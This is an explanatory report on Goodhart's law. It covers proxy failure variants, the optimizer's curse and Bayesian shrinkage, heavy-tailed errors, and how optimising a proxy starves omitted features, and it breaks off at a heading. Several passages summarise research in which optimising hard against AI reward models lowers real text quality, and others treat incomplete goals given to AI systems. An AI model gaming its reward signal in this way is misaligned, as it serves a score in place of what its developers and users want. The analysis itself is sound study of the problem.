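# What goes wrong when one measure of value is optimised too hard

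## Proxies, true value and optimisation pressure

An agent that cannot measure what it cares about usually measures something simpler and tries to maximise that. People have described the resulting problem, known as Goodhart's law, in central banking, factories, schools and machine learning. For example, the members of a university department want to do good research. Nobody can measure good research at the end of the year, so the department counts publications, and it hires, promotes and plans its work to raise the count.

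The department's true value is everything it cares about, including findings that hold up, questions worth asking, and probably some things that no member of staff could put into words. The publication count is a proxy, a simpler, measurable stand-in that the department optimises instead. The department computes this score from a model of value, which is an explicit account of what is good, with its assumptions. Its model is roughly that good research ends in a paper, referees turn bad papers away, and one paper is worth about as much as another. These assumptions may be close to true in a department that has never counted its publications.

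Optimisation pressure is how strongly the agent drives its choices towards high proxy scores. A department applies a little pressure if it hires whichever of two applicants has more papers. It applies a great deal if it hires the most published of three hundred applicants, ties salaries to publication count and drops every project that will not yield a paper within the year.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) put the same set-up into symbols in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. A system has a set *S* of possible states, and the true goal *G* and a metric *M* each give every state *s* a number. The agent does not know *G* well enough to act on it, so it acts on *M* instead. It picks a threshold *c* and allows only states where *M(s)* ≥ *c*. Raising *c* increases the optimisation pressure. They call it a Goodhart effect when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between *G* and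 *M* collapse. This report needs a slightly wider notion, a Goodhart failure, which is any weakening or reversal of that relationship caused by optimising the proxy.

### Where the idea comes from

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began to use the money supply as a guide for controlling inflation, and each bank chose the monetary aggregate that had kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst in the aggregates the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In his later account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this "a humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation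 and no deeper analysis.

The American social scientist Donald Campbell proposed a law similar to Goodhart's, and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, thinks Campbell's probably came first. Campbell held that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more "corruption pressures" bear on the indicator, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In *'Improving ratings'*, which is about the audit of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) gave the law its most quoted wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

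Goodhart and Strathern say that the number no longer tracks what it used to track. Campbell adds that the thing being measured gets worse. A measure can become unreliable while the results are still better than they were before anyone used it, and much of the confusion about Goodhart's law comes from treating these two claims as one.

### Four ways for the link to break

Garrabrant sorted the failures into four variants, which his paper with Manheim then worked out.

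In a *regressional* failure, an agent that selects for the proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. In the simplest model, the proxy is the goal plus noise (*M* = *G* + noise). The applicant with the longest publication list is probably good, but she is probably also lucky in her co-authors or in working in a field where papers are short. If quality and luck are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, an applicant with 20 more papers than average is, on average, only 10 papers' worth better. A closely related effect is the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to turn out worse than estimated.

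An *extremal* failure happens because situations in which the proxy is very high may differ from the ordinary ones in which the agent learned to trust it. Among people who publish between two and eight papers a year, the number of papers may well correlate with ability. Someone who publishes seventy is doing a different job, perhaps running a large laboratory and being listed as an author on every paper it produces.

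A *causal* failure requires the agent to intervene in a way that changes the proxy by a path that bypasses the goal. For example, if the head of department tells everyone to split each study into three papers, the paper count triples but the research doesn't change.

*Adversarial* failures come from other agents pursuing their own aims. For example, applicants who have learned how the department hires start adding one another's names to their papers.

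The variants often occur together. The most important distinction in practice is between selecting and intervening. A department can suffer regressional and extremal failures by choosing among people and projects without changing them, but causal failures arise only when it intervenes.

### Does the regressional kind deserve the name?

Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect the most fundamental of the four because any inexact metric will diverge from the goal at extreme values, so no choice of measure avoids it. A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, replies that the regressional effect isn't Goodhart's law at all.

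The post makes its argument with a basketball example. Height correlates imperfectly with ability, and the best player may be only 6'3". Suppose that taller players are still better on average, even among the very tall, and that none of the other three failures is present. A coach who picks by height will miss the best player. But height was an imperfect measure before he started, and it is no worse among the very tall, so it has not "ceased to be a good measure", and no regularity has collapsed. (The correlation coefficient does usually shrink within a narrow band of tall people, but the post sets this aside as a technicality.) The post adopts a strict version of the law, on which attempts to optimise a goal through an imperfect proxy will often fail by more than anyone should expect from the imperfect correlation alone. The coach's error would count only under a looser version, which says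 just that such attempts will often fail.

A rival typology gives this some support. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, by Mateusz at the research group Convergence Analysis, counts a result as a Goodhart failure only if it falls short of what the agent expected and the agent, on learning this, sees that it should have acted differently. Noise that simply adds to the outcome does not change which action is best, so the typology treats it as mild.

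The critics seem to be right about the word. In Manheim and Garrabrant's own simple model, with bell-curve errors, the expected value of *G* keeps rising in a straight line with *M*, which is hard to call a collapse. The effect still belongs in any account of overdone optimisation, partly because it is always present, and partly because the straight line depends on the shape of the errors and can bend when they have heavier tails.

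### An honest agent can defeat itself

Three of the four variants of Goodhart's law need only one actor, though people usually illustrate the law with stories about cheats. Even without ambitious applicants or idle professors, a department whose members all sincerely want good research and trust their paper count will hire some lucky people, because luck raises the count. When they compare plans for next year, they will also prefer the one with more and thinner papers, because it scores better on their measure.

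One of the paper's two authors, replying to the forum post, went further and said that all failures among several agents are really single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. That seems right at least in that a cheat can only exploit a gap between proxy and true value that already exists.

Selecting people by a measure can cause harm even if none of them changes their behaviour in response. Manheim gives the example of colleges that admit students on high-school grades. Other things equal, students who take easier classes get higher grades, so the colleges may end up with students who care more about grades than about learning. Research careers may work the same way. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection* sets out the steps: hiring committees favour people with many publications, high output tends to go with less rigour,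 and successful researchers pass their methods on. Methods then get worse "even if no one actively changes their behaviour strategically". In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath simulate this process with competing laboratories, of which the successful ones spread. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* summarises the central finding as being that incentives to publish more can lower the overall quality of research and raise the rate of false discoveries, whatever individual researchers intend. The simulation shows that the mechanism can work under its assumptions, but not how much of the bad science in real journals it explains.

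Hood and Piotrowska, in *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, describe gaming as tactical behaviour that secures some benefit by getting around rules or exploiting fuzzy categories. They note that the word does not appear in Goodhart's original formulation. Their classic example is a Soviet cartoon, perhaps apocryphal, of a factory that meets its annual target for nails, set in tons, by making one gigantic nail. The nail is real and no rule forbids it, so gaming differs from lying and is closer to tax avoidance than to tax evasion.

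In practice the two overlap. In a later account, Goodhart notes that authorities who have set a target often want to be able to say they met it, and so may distort their own conduct or ignore it when others manipulate the result. The distinction still affects which remedies work. Manheim separates specifying a metric closer to the goal from stopping people from gaming the gap that remains, and for the latter he considers secrecy, randomisation and choosing the metric after the fact. None of these helps the sincere department, which cannot keep its measure secret from itself. It can only find a better proxy or put less pressure on the one it has.

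### Three curves

As optimisation pressure increases, the proxy always rises, because it is what is being optimised. True value may also keep rising, though more slowly than the proxy, or it may level off, or it may peak and then fall.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe the problem as the point at which further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful". Further optimisation is ineffective if true value has levelled off, because the department wastes its effort, and harmful if true value has passed its peak, because the department loses research that it would have had by pushing less. The harmful case is called overoptimisation, in which true value has started to fall while the proxy still rises.

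The department can follow any of the three curves. If it only hires from a list of applicants, and luck follows a bell curve, the expected quality of the top-ranked applicant keeps rising as the list gets longer. If it has already made its real improvements and now raises the count by splitting studies, true value stays level. Some invented numbers illustrate the third curve. The department has 1,000 working days a year. Every paper takes 20 days to write and submit, regardless of its content, and the staff divide the remaining days equally among the papers as research time. A paper's value is the square root of the research days behind it, so early days add more than later ones. With *n* papers, total value is *n* × √(1000/*n* − 20).

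| Papers per year (proxy) | Research days per paper | Worth of each paper | Total worth (true value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 180 | 13.4 | 67 |
| 10 | 80 | 8.9 | 89 |
| 25 | 20 | 4.5 | 112 |
| 40 | 5 | 2.2 | 89 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Going from 5 papers to 25 is good for everyone, and a department that had been publishing too little would be right to start counting. At 40 papers, it has four times the output it had at 10 but the same true value. At 50, it does no research at all, even though nobody in the department cheats. If its records cover only years with between 5 and 25 papers, they contain no example of true value falling as the count rises.

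Real evidence is harder to interpret, and the shape of the curve is disputed even for publication counts, which a whole country tried. Butler, in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, reported that Australia's share of the papers in a large citation index had risen by 25% in a decade, while its citation impact fell from sixth place among 11 OECD countries in 1988 to tenth by 1993. She linked the extra papers to a funding formula based on publication counts. Her companion paper, *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas*, adds that many universities passed the money on to the departments or individuals who had "earned" it. These findings seem to show a peak and a fall, but the companion paper dates the first money distributed under such a formula to the mid-1990s, after the drop to tenth place. A later reanalysis with longer time series rejected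 Butler's conclusion and found that quality had risen along with output. Citations are also a proxy themselves.

An agent cannot tell from its proxy score which curve it is on, because the score rises on all of them. The curve depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed, what the proxy leaves out, and whether the model of value still holds in the situations optimisation leads to.

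## Choosing the highest estimate selects for error

Even if a proxy leaves nothing out and its estimates of true value are right on average, an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate will still tend to get less than it expected. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect and proposed a remedy in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

They had business decisions in mind. A firm choosing between investments pays for a study that estimates the value of each one. The estimate is *M*, and the true value *G* is the figure the firm would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. The study might cost $50,000, while working out the true values might cost millions.

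### Why the winner disappoints

The estimates are unbiased if, for any option named in advance, the average of *M* over many repetitions of the study equals *G*. Even then, the winner's estimate tends to be too high, as Ben-Haim (2019) shows with a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The proof compares the winner, which has the highest estimate, with the best option, which has the highest true value.

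1. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, or it would not have won.
2. The winner's true value is no higher than the best option's true value.
3. So the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's estimate exceeds its own true value.
4. Which option is best does not depend on the study, so the best option's estimate is right on average. The winner's estimate is therefore right on average or too high.

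It is too high whenever noise has some chance of lifting a different option to the top.

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, all truly worth zero. The estimates are independent and follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of one. All three are negative only one time in eight, so the highest is usually positive. It averages 0.85, so a firm that chooses the option with the highest estimate gets 0.85 less than it expects, on average. When the options are equally good, this average disappointment is 85% of the standard deviation of the estimates for three options, 103% for four and 154% for ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post on the result, quotes a textbook figure of about twice the standard deviation for thirty.

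Disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, because noise is then less likely to change which option has the highest estimate. It shrinks more slowly than the original paper reported. A simulation error had affected the original figures, and Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced them in their *Correction* after a reader noticed a problem. The table shows some of the results for three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, in units of the standard deviation of the estimates.

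| Gap between true values (Δ) | Expected disappointment, 2006 | Expected disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

With a gap of one standard deviation, the firm picks the best option almost three times out of four but still overestimates what it will get by about half a standard deviation.

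Errors that the options share inflate the winner's estimate less. Take two equally good options, and suppose each estimate is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, and the winner's estimate is 5 too high on average. If the errors always match, the winner's estimate is right on average. Two plans for developing the same oil field could have nearly matching errors, since both rest on the same guess about how much oil is there. If the errors always have opposite signs, the winner's estimate is 10 too high every time.

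### A bad forecast need not be a bad choice

The firm with three worthless options could not have chosen better. As the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in a 2026 blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, the curse is that the agent is too optimistic about its choice, which may well have been the right one.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate the two problems for companies that test several versions of a product and launch the winner: the gap between the winner's estimate and its true value, and regret, the gap between the winner's true value and that of the best version. In their simulations, no correction was best for every aim. When the versions were similar, cross-fitting, which uses one part of the data to pick the winner and another to estimate its value, gave the best forecasts. But to keep regret low, they recommend the uncorrected estimates wherever the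 versions differ at all. Regret depends only on which version wins, and all versions are equally noisy in their set-up, so a company has little to gain by reordering them.

The forecast still matters when the agent has to compare the winning option with something other than its rivals, such as its cost. Suppose the winning project costs 220 and has an estimated benefit of 250. A firm that trusts the estimate will go ahead, but if winners with an estimate of 250 are worth only 200 on average, it will lose 20 on average.

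### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy and combine it with what the agent expected before the study. If true values and errors both follow bell curves and are independent of each other, this takes one line:

adjusted estimate = *k* × estimate + (1 − *k*) × prior expectation

The shrinkage factor *k* depends on how large the errors are compared with the real differences between options:

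*k* = 1 / (1 + (standard deviation of errors / standard deviation of true values)²)

For example, an evaluator estimates how many lives various charitable programmes save per million dollars. The true values have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100, and the errors have a standard deviation of 50. The ratio of the errors' standard deviation to that of the true values is 0.5, so *k* is 1/(1 + 0.5²), or 0.8. The evaluator should therefore treat an estimate of 250 lives as 200. If the errors had a standard deviation of 200, *k* would be 1/(1 + 2²), or 0.2, and the same estimate would shrink to 50.

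The factor *k* is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences. In the first case, the true values contribute a variance of 10,000 and the errors 2,500, so real differences account for 80% of the total. In the applicant example, real differences and errors contribute equally, so *k* is 0.5 and an applicant with 20 more papers than average is, on average, only 10 papers' worth better.

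Shrinkage removes the curse because it starts from what the agent knows, which is the estimates and not the true values. Unbiased estimates are right on average for given true values, while shrunken estimates are right on average for given estimates. An agent that has already taken all the estimates into account learns nothing more from the fact that one of them is the highest. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for online experiments at Meta. A 2026 paper under the same title simulated 10,000 experiments and kept those whose results passed a threshold. The raw estimates for the selected experiments were too high on average, but the shrunken ones were right on average wherever the threshold lay, as long as the prior was correct.

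### Noisy options win too often

If all options have the same prior and equally noisy estimates, shrinkage lowers the high estimates proportionally without changing their order. When some estimates are noisier than others, an agent that doesn't shrink them makes worse choices as well as worse forecasts.

A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labelled 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins but have unreliable labels, which the commenter generated by adding one random number between 0 and 20 to the real count and subtracting another. The labels came out as 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Someone who chose the box with the highest label, 60, would get five fewer coins than the accurately labelled box holds, and so would someone who chose any of the other four boxes labelled above 50.

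A 2026 toy model of charity evaluation, which Gelman praises in his post, shows how much this can matter. An evaluator ranks 30 programmes by estimated lives saved per million dollars. The true values again have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100, and in the first version all the errors have a standard deviation of 50. Over ten thousand runs, the top estimate was typically about 50 lives too high, an overestimate of about 25%, but the evaluator still picked the best programme slightly more than half the time.

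In the second version, 15 programmes are "grounded", with the same errors as before, and 15 are "speculative", with errors four times as large. The speculative programmes are no better or worse on average. A speculative programme had the highest estimate in 93% of runs, and it was usually the wrong choice. An evaluator that ignored the speculative programmes saved nearly twice as many lives on average as one that chose the programme with the highest estimate.

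The shrinkage formula gives almost the same answer without a simulation. The highest of 15 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 1.74 standard deviations above the mean. Estimates of grounded programmes have a standard deviation of about 112 (the square root of 100² + 50²), so the highest averages about 194. The programme's true value averages 80% of that, or 155 lives. Estimates of speculative programmes have a standard deviation of about 224, so the highest averages about 388, but the true value averages only 20% of that, or 78 lives. Because 388 is higher than 194, the evaluator chooses the speculative programme and saves 78 lives instead of 155.

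Shrinking the estimates before ranking them fixes this. A speculative programme then needs an estimate four times as high to tie with a grounded one. In the simulation, the adjusted ranking favoured a grounded programme about 90% of the time and chose correctly between the two kinds about 75% of the time. It also saved slightly more lives than ignoring speculative programmes.

This doesn't show that speculative causes are worse, because the result depends heavily on the model's assumption that they vary in true value exactly as much as grounded ones do. If the true values of speculative causes had a standard deviation of 400 instead of 100, *k* would be 0.8 for both kinds, and the best-looking speculative programme would really save about four times as many lives as its grounded rival. Some people who favour speculative causes believe something like this. Nothing in the toy model rules this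 out, but they need evidence about the spread of true values, which high estimates alone don't provide.

### Does selecting harder still help?

If errors follow a bell curve and are equally large for every option, choosing from more options always raises the average true value of the one chosen. In the first version of the toy model, the programme with the highest estimate out of 30 saves about 183 lives on average. With 1,000 programmes to choose from, that rises to about 290, and with a million, to about 435. The overestimate also grows, from 46 lives with 30 programmes to 109 with a million, so the evaluator is more disappointed even though the chosen programme saves more lives.

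This depends on how the errors are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, very large errors are so rare that a very high score usually reflects real merit together with some luck. But when the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls off more slowly than any exponential curve, a very high score is usually due to one huge error.

Suppose half of all programmes are worth 100 and half are worth nothing, and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 100. A programme that scores 500 is either a good one with an error of 400 or a worthless one with an error of 500. If the errors follow a bell curve, an error of 400 is 90 times as common as an error of 500, so the programme is almost certainly good. If instead the errors have the same standard deviation but a heavy tail, with the frequency of an error *x* proportional to 1/(1 + (*x*/100)²)²,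 an error of 400 is only 2.3 times as common as an error of 500, and the chance that the programme is good is 70%. The following table gives the results for other scores.

| Score | Expected true value, bell-curve errors | Expected true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62 | 80 |
| 200 | 82 | 86 |
| 300 | 92 | 80 |
| 500 | 99 | 70 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 60 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 55 |

With heavy-tailed errors, true value peaks at a score of about 160 and then falls towards 50, the value expected from a random choice. Up to a score of 200, the heavy-tailed measure is the better of the two. An evaluator that tested both measures on ordinary programmes would probably prefer it, and would then do badly by picking the highest score from a long list.

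Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both columns. They assume that the error is independent of true value and, like Manheim and Garrabrant, model optimisation as a rising threshold that options must pass. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value of the accepted options grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error has a heavy tail and the tail of true value is sufficiently lighter, the expected true value of the accepted options falls back to the average of all options. They call this outcome "catastrophic", although the agent loses only the benefit of selecting and ends up no worse off than if it had never selected.

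El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work through several distributions that together produce all three curves that true value can follow. If true value lies between 0 and 1 and the errors follow an exponential distribution, expected true value rises and then stays exactly level. If the errors follow a power law, which has a heavy tail, it rises and then drops sharply to where it started. If true value and the errors both follow bell curves, it keeps rising.

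They also consider the case where true value has a heavy tail, and then the result depends on which tail is heavier. If the error's tail is heavier, the proxy and true value become negatively correlated among the top scores. If the tail of true value is sufficiently heavier, the correlation among the top scores approaches one, and the proxy gets more reliable the harder the agent selects. This is the best argument for selecting hard among charitable causes, provided that causes differ by enormous factors.

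El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a pessimistic rule of thumb for how selective an agent can be before harm begins. If the overall correlation between proxy and true value is 0.9, the agent should not select more narrowly than roughly the top half of the options. To select the top 1% safely, it would need a correlation of 0.99995. But the rule suits cases in which true value has a ceiling and the errors don't. In one of their own examples, where true value and error both have power-law tails and the error's tail is heavier, the harm begins only when the agent selects about one option in four million. Correlation alone therefore seems to be a poor guide to how selective an agent can safely be.

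### Benign, weak and strong

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) classifies what can happen as the agent raises the minimum score it accepts.

| Regime | Correlation between proxy and true value among accepted options | Expected true value of accepted options |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
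| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

Bell-curve errors belong to the benign regime. Among options with extremely high scores, small differences in score carry almost no information about true value, so the correlation disappears, but the options are still excellent. (The forum post with the basketball example set this technicality aside.) The paper gives a formula that also covers errors correlated with true value. If *a* is the variance of true value, *b* the variance of the errors and *c* their covariance, expected true value grows in proportion to the threshold, at a rate of (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*). When *c* is zero, this rate is again the shrinkage factor.

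The labels can be confusing because El-Mhamdi and Hoang earlier used "strong" for any negative correlation among the top scores. Under the newer definitions, an independent heavy-tailed error causes only the weak form, since true value falls back to the average and no further. True value falls all the way down only if the errors are larger for worse options.

Majka and El-Mhamdi construct such a case, in which the less an option is worth, the larger its error tends to be. A real example might be business plans with so little substance that nothing constrains their projections. An agent that selects for very high scores then gets mostly options with large errors, and most of those are nearly worthless. Expected true value goes to zero, the lowest it can be. Surprisingly, it gets there faster in this case when the errors have a lighter tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe an even worse case,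 in which true value has no lower limit and the worst options have the errors with the heaviest tails. Selection then makes the expected outcome infinitely bad, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value.

When errors depend on true value, they can undo the benefits of selection even without heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. Options within one standard deviation of the average have bell-curve errors with a variance of four, and all other options have no error. Every estimate is unbiased, but almost all of the very high estimates belong to mediocre options, because only their estimates can be wrong. The expected true value of the accepted options therefore falls back to the average. The speculative programmes in the toy model also won because their estimates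 were noisier, but there the noise was unrelated to how good a programme was.

### Which regime do real proxies fall into?

There is little direct evidence. Kwa and colleagues studied reward models, which are AI models whose scores for texts stand in for human preferences when developers train language models. When one such model scored 16,000 texts written by a language model, the scores roughly followed a bell curve. A second test, on random strings of text, was ambiguous. Overall, they conclude that the errors are probably light-tailed. Yet earlier experiments by other researchers had found that optimising hard for such scores makes the real quality of the texts decline. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, though they allow that a more thorough search might still find heavy tails.

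El-Mhamdi and Hoang expect heavy tails wherever a choice feeds back into the conditions that produced the estimate. They simulate a company choosing one of 100,000 recommendation algorithms. The company's measure correctly describes what users like, but underestimates how far their tastes will drift towards what they have already watched. Across all the algorithms, the measure has a correlation of 0.8 with true value. Yet the algorithm that scores highest on the measure has a true value of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best algorithm. The simulation is too simple to be compelling evidence, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge, but it shows that choosing by a measure that correlates well with true value can still lose 98% of the value available.

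Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a stronger conclusion about general-purpose AI. They argue that without a mathematical description of the error, nobody can tell in advance whether a gap between proxy and goal is harmful, or at what point further optimisation starts to do damage. This seems right, and it also applies to charities and university departments. They also say that the strong regime is plausibly the default, because the more favourable outcomes need narrow conditions. This is harder to accept, because the strong regime also needs particular conditions, namely errors that are worst where true value is lowest. Being unable to locate the point where damage starts also does not show that it is near.

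### What shrinkage needs to know

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* calls the solution "rather straightforward", and in principle it is. An agent with the correct prior and a correct description of its errors can compute the expected true value of every option and choose the highest, which deals with unequal noise, heavy tails and dependence together. But the agent must know how true values vary, how large the errors are and how they are related, and it usually knows none of these well.

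An evaluator can't tell from the estimates alone how much of their spread comes from error. In the toy model, true values have a standard deviation of 100 and errors have a standard deviation of 50, so the estimates have a standard deviation of about 112. Swapping the two would give the same spread, but *k* would be 0.2 instead of 0.8, and an estimate of 250 would be worth 50 instead of 200. Repeating the studies would help, because disagreement between two studies of the same programme is a sign of how noisy they are. But an error that both studies share, such as the same wrong assumption, won't make them disagree.

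The prior matters most where the evidence is weakest. With a *k* of 0.2, the prior expectation gets four-fifths of the weight. An evaluator who expects speculative programmes to save no lives will adjust an estimate of 250 to 50, while a colleague who expects 100 will adjust it to 130. One commenter on the forum post objects that it isn't obvious which prior to use. Mudd and colleagues also warn that such methods are sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so when the agent is selecting winners. Their own method adds a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment to reduce this sensitivity. They can draw on the record of a large experimentation platform, but a funder comparing thirty programmes, most of which nobody will ever measure properly, has far less data.

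Correlated errors can make shrinkage harmful. Suppose the estimates for all speculative programmes rest on one shared guess, which is their only source of error. Then every estimate may be far off, but the differences between them are exactly right. An evaluator who shrinks each estimate separately by a factor of 0.2 will reduce a real difference of 100 lives to 20, and so may pass over an excellent programme.

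When errors are heavy-tailed, a higher score can indicate a lower expected value. In the worked case with heavy-tailed errors, a programme that scores 200 is worth 86 on average and one that scores 500 is worth 70, so the evaluator should prefer the 200. The simple formula will always favour the 500, because multiplying both scores by the same factor doesn't change their order. To choose correctly, the evaluator has to know how common errors of 400 and 500 are. An error above 400 occurs about once in 325 estimates, so an evaluator that has checked 50 old estimates against reality has probably never seen one.

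Another commenter on the forum post asks whether adjusting the estimates just produces new estimates with the same problem. It doesn't if the prior and the error model are correct. If the evaluator has guessed them, however, the problem can recur, because some discounts will be too harsh and others too mild, and the top-ranked programme will tend to be one whose discount was too mild. A less ambitious response is to study the leading options again before choosing, and the charity evaluator GiveWell relies on this kind of scrutiny instead of a formal correction. New evidence makes the estimates less noisy, so the choice depends less on the evaluator's guess about how noisy they were.

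## Why starving what the proxy leaves out costs so much

The optimizer's curse comes from errors, so an agent with perfect measurements would escape it, but that agent would still face a more basic problem. Its resources are limited, and whatever it uses to raise its proxy it cannot use for anything else it cares about. An omitted feature is anything that contributes to true value but is not part of the proxy. Maximising the proxy drains every omitted feature that competes for the same resources. The department that writes 50 papers a year, for example, counts its papers exactly but has no days left for research.

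### The last units cost the most

Suppose a town council has 100 million to divide between clinics and schools. Spending *x* million on clinics does √*x* units of good, and spending *y* million on schools does √*y*. Both have diminishing returns, so the first million does 1 unit of good and the hundredth adds only 0.05. The council can measure the good done by clinics exactly but cannot measure the good done by schools, so it uses √*x* as its proxy and raises *x*.

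| Clinics (*x*) | Schools (*y*) | Proxy (√*x*) | True value (√*x* + √*y*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96 | 2.00 | 11.80 |
| 25 | 75 | 5.00 | 13.66 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 81 | 19 | 9.00 | 13.36 |
| 99 | 1 | 9.95 | 10.95 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

Up to *x* = 50, the council is right to follow its proxy. Beyond that, following it does harm, but very little at first. Moving 31 million from schools to clinics, from *x* = 50 to *x* = 81, lowers true value by 0.78. Moving the remaining 19 million raises the proxy score from 9 to its maximum of 10 but lowers true value by 3.36, over four times as much. The final million alone lowers it by 0.95, more than the whole move from 50 to 81.

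Each transfer takes money from schools, where it is getting scarcer, and adds it to clinics, where it is already plentiful. Near an even split, a million does about as much good in either place, so a mistake in the split hardly matters. At *x* = 81, a little extra money would do twice as much good in schools as in clinics, and at *x* = 99, ten times as much. The council will end up with no schools whether it keeps moving the money itself or always picks the budget with the best clinics from a list that other people have drawn up.

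Without diminishing returns, the result can be different. If each million always did one unit of good in either place, true value would be 100 however the council split the money, and ignoring schools would do no harm. With increasing returns, the council would do best to spend everything on one of them. For example, a town with enough money for one bridge should build one whole bridge rather than two halves, because half a bridge is useless.

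The loss also grows with the number of things the proxy omits. Suppose an agent has a budget of 100 to spend on 100 equally valued goods, and each good is again worth the square root of what the agent spends on it. An even split gives each good a value of 1, for a total of 100. If the proxy covers only one good, the agent spends everything on it and gets √100, or 10, which is a tenth of the attainable value. If the proxy covers more goods and the agent splits the budget evenly among them, the share of the attainable value it gets is the square root of the share of goods covered. That is 71% when the proxy covers 50 goods and 95% when it covers 90.

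How fast returns diminish matters just as much. If the value of each of 100 goods were the spending on it raised to the power of 0.9, which is close to constant returns, spending everything on one good would yield 63% of the attainable value. With a power of 0.1, it would yield 1.6%. If value were logarithmic in spending, it would fall without limit as spending on any good approached zero, so omitting one good would be as disastrous as omitting 99.

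### Omitted features end at their minimum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of the drain. The paper is about a person who gives an AI system an incomplete goal, but the mathematics doesn't depend on that.

In the model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature the person cares about. True value rises with every feature. A cost function, which also rises with every feature, determines which states are feasible, so past some point more of one feature means less of another. Each feature also has a lower bound. The proxy depends on only some features and rises with each of those. The agent can take any route through feasible states towards the highest proxy score it can reach.

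The paper's first theorem is that if this process settles in a final state, every omitted feature is at its lower bound there. Suppose an omitted feature were still above its lower bound. The agent could reduce it slightly, which would free some resources without changing the proxy score, and then use those resources to increase a feature that the proxy does count. This would raise the score, so the agent had not yet reached the highest score. In the town, this argument applies to every budget that still includes any money for schools.

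In their example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so in the model the squares of the four numbers can add up to no more than 100. The designers can measure revenue and, with some effort, engagement, so they optimise those two. True value rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two features they optimise.

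An invented example shows how sharp the fall can be. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, none can go below zero, and the site always keeps the two values in each pair equal. True value starts at 16 and peaks at 20, when all four features are at 5. It falls back to 16 when revenue and engagement reach 7 and the other two fall to 1. The proxy score is then 14, out of a possible 14.14. To gain that last 1%, the site gives up its remaining diversity and well-being, and true value drops from 16 to 14.14.

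True value in this example is a plain sum, so a unit of revenue is worth as much at 7 as at 1. Returns diminish because each further unit of revenue takes up more of the limited attention than the one before. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of a feature as the true value added by a small increase in it, divided by the attention that increase takes up. Revenue starts with seven times the sensitivity of diversity, but when revenue is at 7 and diversity at 1, the ratio is reversed.

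This also explains why a little optimisation usually helps. Another of their theorems covers a proxy that includes the features with the highest sensitivities and gives them the same value as the person does. If the agent lowers omitted features only as far as its gains require, any small improvement in the proxy also improves true value. People who choose to measure what they are most short of will often start with such a proxy. The guarantee doesn't hold if the agent lowers omitted features further than necessary, because it might then give up a great deal of diversity for a trivial gain in revenue.

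### Compactness

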